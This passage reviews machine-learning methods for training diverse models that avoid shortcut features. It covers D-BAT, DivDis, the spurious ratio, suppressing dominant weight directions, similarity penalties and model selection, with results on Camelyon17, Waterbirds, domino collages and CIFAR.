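D-BAT's gains on natural images varied by dataset. The largest was on Camelyon17, where the task is to recognise tumours in tissue images from a hospital that did not contribute to the labelled data. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital, and to 88.8% with unlabelled images from a different hospital. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.7%. On Office-Home, which contains everyday objects in several visual styles, the gain for a single network was within the variation between runs.

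The Camelyon17 result is useful in practice, but it does not show which features the second network used. Hospitals may differ in staining, equipment and patients, and nobody has separated these differences into a simple feature and a complex one. The network may have learned a new feature or merely become less sensitive to one that varies between hospitals.

On the version of Waterbirds without exceptions, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary ensemble. Lee and colleagues also tested the gradient penalty with two networks on this dataset, but it reached only 33.4%. Unlabelled images with mismatched backgrounds seem to explain DivDis's advantage. DivDis needed such images, but they did not have to be rare or carefully chosen.

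### The right mixture of unlabelled images

The two groups disagreed about which loss is correct. Pagliardini and colleagues objected that minimizing mutual information can lead to the wrong rule if all the unlabelled images are mismatches. In the example with white bears and black swans, the colour and shape rules always give opposite answers, so one answer determines the other and their mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible value. The DivDis loss would therefore push a head away from shape as strongly as from colour.

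Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, showed that the D-BAT and DivDis losses suit different mixtures of unlabelled images. They define the spurious ratio as the share of these images on which the spurious feature gives the right label. D-BAT works best at a ratio of 0, where the feature is always wrong, and DivDis at 0.5, where it is right half the time.

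They proved this for a plane in which two continuous features separate the labelled classes equally well. The first classifier uses one feature, and the second should find the other:

| Spurious ratio | Second classifier with D-BAT | Second classifier with DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The other feature | An equal mixture of both features |
| 0.5 | The first classifier with its answers reversed | The other feature |

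The proof for DivDis covers a version that trains the classifiers one after another. At a ratio of 0.5, half the unlabelled images resemble labelled ones, and the first classifier gets them right. D-BAT still penalises the second classifier for agreeing with the first on these images, so the second learns to get them wrong. At a ratio of 0, DivDis looks for a classifier that agrees with the first on half the images, but the correct classifier agrees with it on none.

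Experiments with the domino images followed the same pattern. Moving away from a method's best ratio lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and adjusting the strength of the penalty or the number of classifiers did not make up for the loss. Both methods necessarily fell to chance when the ratio reached 1, because the digit and photograph then match in every unlabelled image.

So both objections were correct for particular data. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the spurious ratio and mixing the two losses accordingly. But a developer may not know the ratio for a large unlabelled collection, and measuring it requires knowing the spurious feature and labelling at least a sample. A developer with that information might also be able to retrain the last layer on balanced data.

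### Suppressing the dominant weight directions

Yunis's thesis describes a method that needs neither unlabelled images nor a comparison of predictions. Its starting point is that training concentrates a network's most important features in a few directions of each weight matrix. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trains a network, blocks those directions and trains again:

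1. Train a network until it has converged.
2. For each weight matrix, find the three input directions with the largest singular values and store them.
3. Start again from new random weights, and remove the stored directions from the weights and from every gradient.
4. Add the new network's strongest directions to the store and repeat.

If the columns of V are the stored directions, each gradient G becomes

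G × (I − V Vᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. With the single stored direction (1, 0), for example, a gradient of (0.8, 0.1) becomes (0, 0.1). The new network can no longer learn anything along the first direction. The method resembles training a second head on unused directions, but it applies to every layer and lets the whole network learn again.

Yunis tested it on the original dominoes with a four-layer fully connected network. To measure how much the network relied on each part of the image, Yunis replaced the digit or the photograph with one from the other class. In the first rounds, swapping the digits raised the error rate to almost 100%, while swapping the photographs had almost no effect. In later rounds, the error rate fell below 50% for swapped digits and rose above 60% for swapped photographs.

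An error rate near 60% can indicate strong reliance on the photographs, because a network that used only the photographs, and recognised just 65% of them, would misclassify 65% of the images with swapped photographs. The strongest directions in the first layer's weights changed in a consistent way, first detecting digits, then responding to finer details of the digits, and only later to the photographs.

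This is direct evidence that the features a network relies on can change even when the simple feature is perfectly predictive. But the later networks made more errors on ordinary test images, because blocking so many directions had made the digits hard to read. The method therefore shifted reliance from one feature to the other and did not produce a network that used both.

There is less evidence that the networks learned to represent the photographs better. A linear classifier decoded the photograph's category from the middle layers with 65.1% accuracy in early rounds and 69.3% in late ones, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. The linear model in the original experiments reached 68.9% from the pixels alone.

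Treating each weight matrix as one long list of numbers did not work, because a network can easily avoid one direction among so many and still use the digit. Training with Muon did not make the network use the photographs either.

### Penalising similar representations

The same method gave little benefit with larger networks. Yunis trained ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet images, concatenated the activations of each ensemble's members, and trained a linear classifier on them to classify CIFAR-100 images. Accuracy was 29.8% for an ensemble trained from different random weights and 30.4% for one trained with blocked directions. The second ensemble's members were about as similar to one another as the first's, so the later networks had probably relearned the same features along other directions.

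A penalty on similar representations worked better. For a batch of images, one can make a table K of how similar every pair of images looks in one network's activations, and a table L for another network. After centring the activations, the penalty is

similarity = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Each new network trains on the usual loss plus a penalty equal to its similarity to a randomly chosen earlier network. The similarity is 1 if the two networks' tables, K, match up to a constant factor. Reordering a network's units does not change K, so reordering them cannot lower the penalty.

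| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 29.8% |
| Ensemble with blocked directions | 30.4% |
| Ensemble with the similarity penalty | 35.7% |

The ordinary ensemble also did better than the wide network, so ordinary ensembles can contain extra information about natural images, even though their members all rely on the digit in the domino images. Natural images have many features of similar difficulty, and different starting weights may lead networks to learn different ones, much as in the synthetic data with equally simple features. A linear classifier trained on the new task can then use whatever the members have learned. This result shows that the information can be decoded from the ensemble, but not that the members use it in their own predictions.

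The gain did not carry over to language models. Yunis trained ensembles of small transformers on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. The ordinary ensemble had a loss of 7.68, where lower is better, and ensembles trained with five versions of the similarity penalty had losses of 7.69 to 7.72. Penalizing similar predictions and changing the weight given to different words made no significant difference either.

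Yunis suggests that the language models satisfied the penalty without changing what they predicted. Their activations became less similar, but the gradients of their prediction losses stayed about as similar as before. In the image networks, both the activations and the gradients became less similar. Predicting the next word may also allow fewer alternative solutions, since a language model cannot reach zero training loss and needs much of its capacity for the task.

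### Choosing the right model

Even with a perfectly diverse collection of models, someone still has to choose which one to use, and the original dominoes give no reason to prefer a photograph classifier to a digit classifier. Held-out images from the same source would not help. If anything, ordinary validation accuracy would favour the digit classifier, since digits are easier to recognise.

Teney and colleagues therefore separate training the networks from selecting one. The selection can use a few labelled examples from the new conditions, edited images that change only one feature, or an expert's judgement about which part of an image should matter. Maps of the input gradients showed which part of a collage each network used, so someone who knew the task could have picked the right network without any new labels.

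Lee and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by labelling only the images on which the heads disagree most. If one head uses colour and the other shape, the correct label of a single white bear is enough to choose between them. One label was also enough on the dominoes. On Waterbirds without exceptions, DivDis with four labelled images from the new conditions did better than retraining the last layer with 128, although DivDis also had unlabelled images from those conditions.

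Many published results assume that the selection succeeds. Teney and colleagues report the highest test accuracy among 64 classifiers, which they describe as the performance possible with an ideal selection strategy. The table compares this with the classifiers' average accuracy on BAR and on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

| Dataset | Collection | Average classifier | Best classifier |
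|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | Ordinary | 62.0% | 64.9% |
| BAR | Gradient penalty | 64.4% | 67.1% |
| PACS | Ordinary | 82.0% | 82.9% |
| PACS | Gradient penalty | 82.9% | 84.2% |

On both datasets, perfect selection from the penalised collection helps slightly more than the penalty itself does. The average classifier also improved, so some of the gain would remain without selection. But the researchers used test images to set the penalty's strength on BAR, and they caution that complex features will not be better on every dataset.

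Averaging the models' predictions avoids choosing between them but doesn't show which is right. If a digit classifier and a photograph classifier disagree with equal confidence about a 0 above a truck, their average is 50% for each class. This uncertainty can be a useful warning that an input differs from the training data. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles on five CIFAR-10 categories and tested them on images from CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles often gave a class a probability above 90%, while most of the probabilities from D-BAT ensembles were below 70%. Accuracy on familiar images was almost the same, at 92% for ordinary ensembles and 91.2% for D-BAT.

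Selection also cannot help if the collection doesn't contain a good model, and diversity alone doesn't guarantee that it will. For example, two test images have four possible labellings, and any two of these differ on at least one image. If the correct labelling is removed, the other three are still diverse, but none gets more than one image right. Benoit and colleagues proved more generally that for n test images, there can be 2n − 1 models, any two of which agree on at most half the images, while none does better than chance.

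The architecture and pretraining limit which features a model can be forced to learn. Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled data the same and trained D-BAT with each of two sets of unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. A fully connected network scored 89.2% with the first set and 55.4% with the second, while a ResNet-18 scored 56.7% and 77.0%. The two architectures tend to learn different shortcuts, and each did well only when its shortcut always gave the wrong answer on the unlabelled images.

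Switching from the best architecture or pretraining to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points on Office-Home and on the version of Waterbirds without exceptions. Training up to five models instead of two did not close the gap, although training more models had improved the gradient penalty's results on collages. The network with the highest ImageNet accuracy did poorly on both datasets, so ImageNet accuracy was no guide to choosing an architecture.
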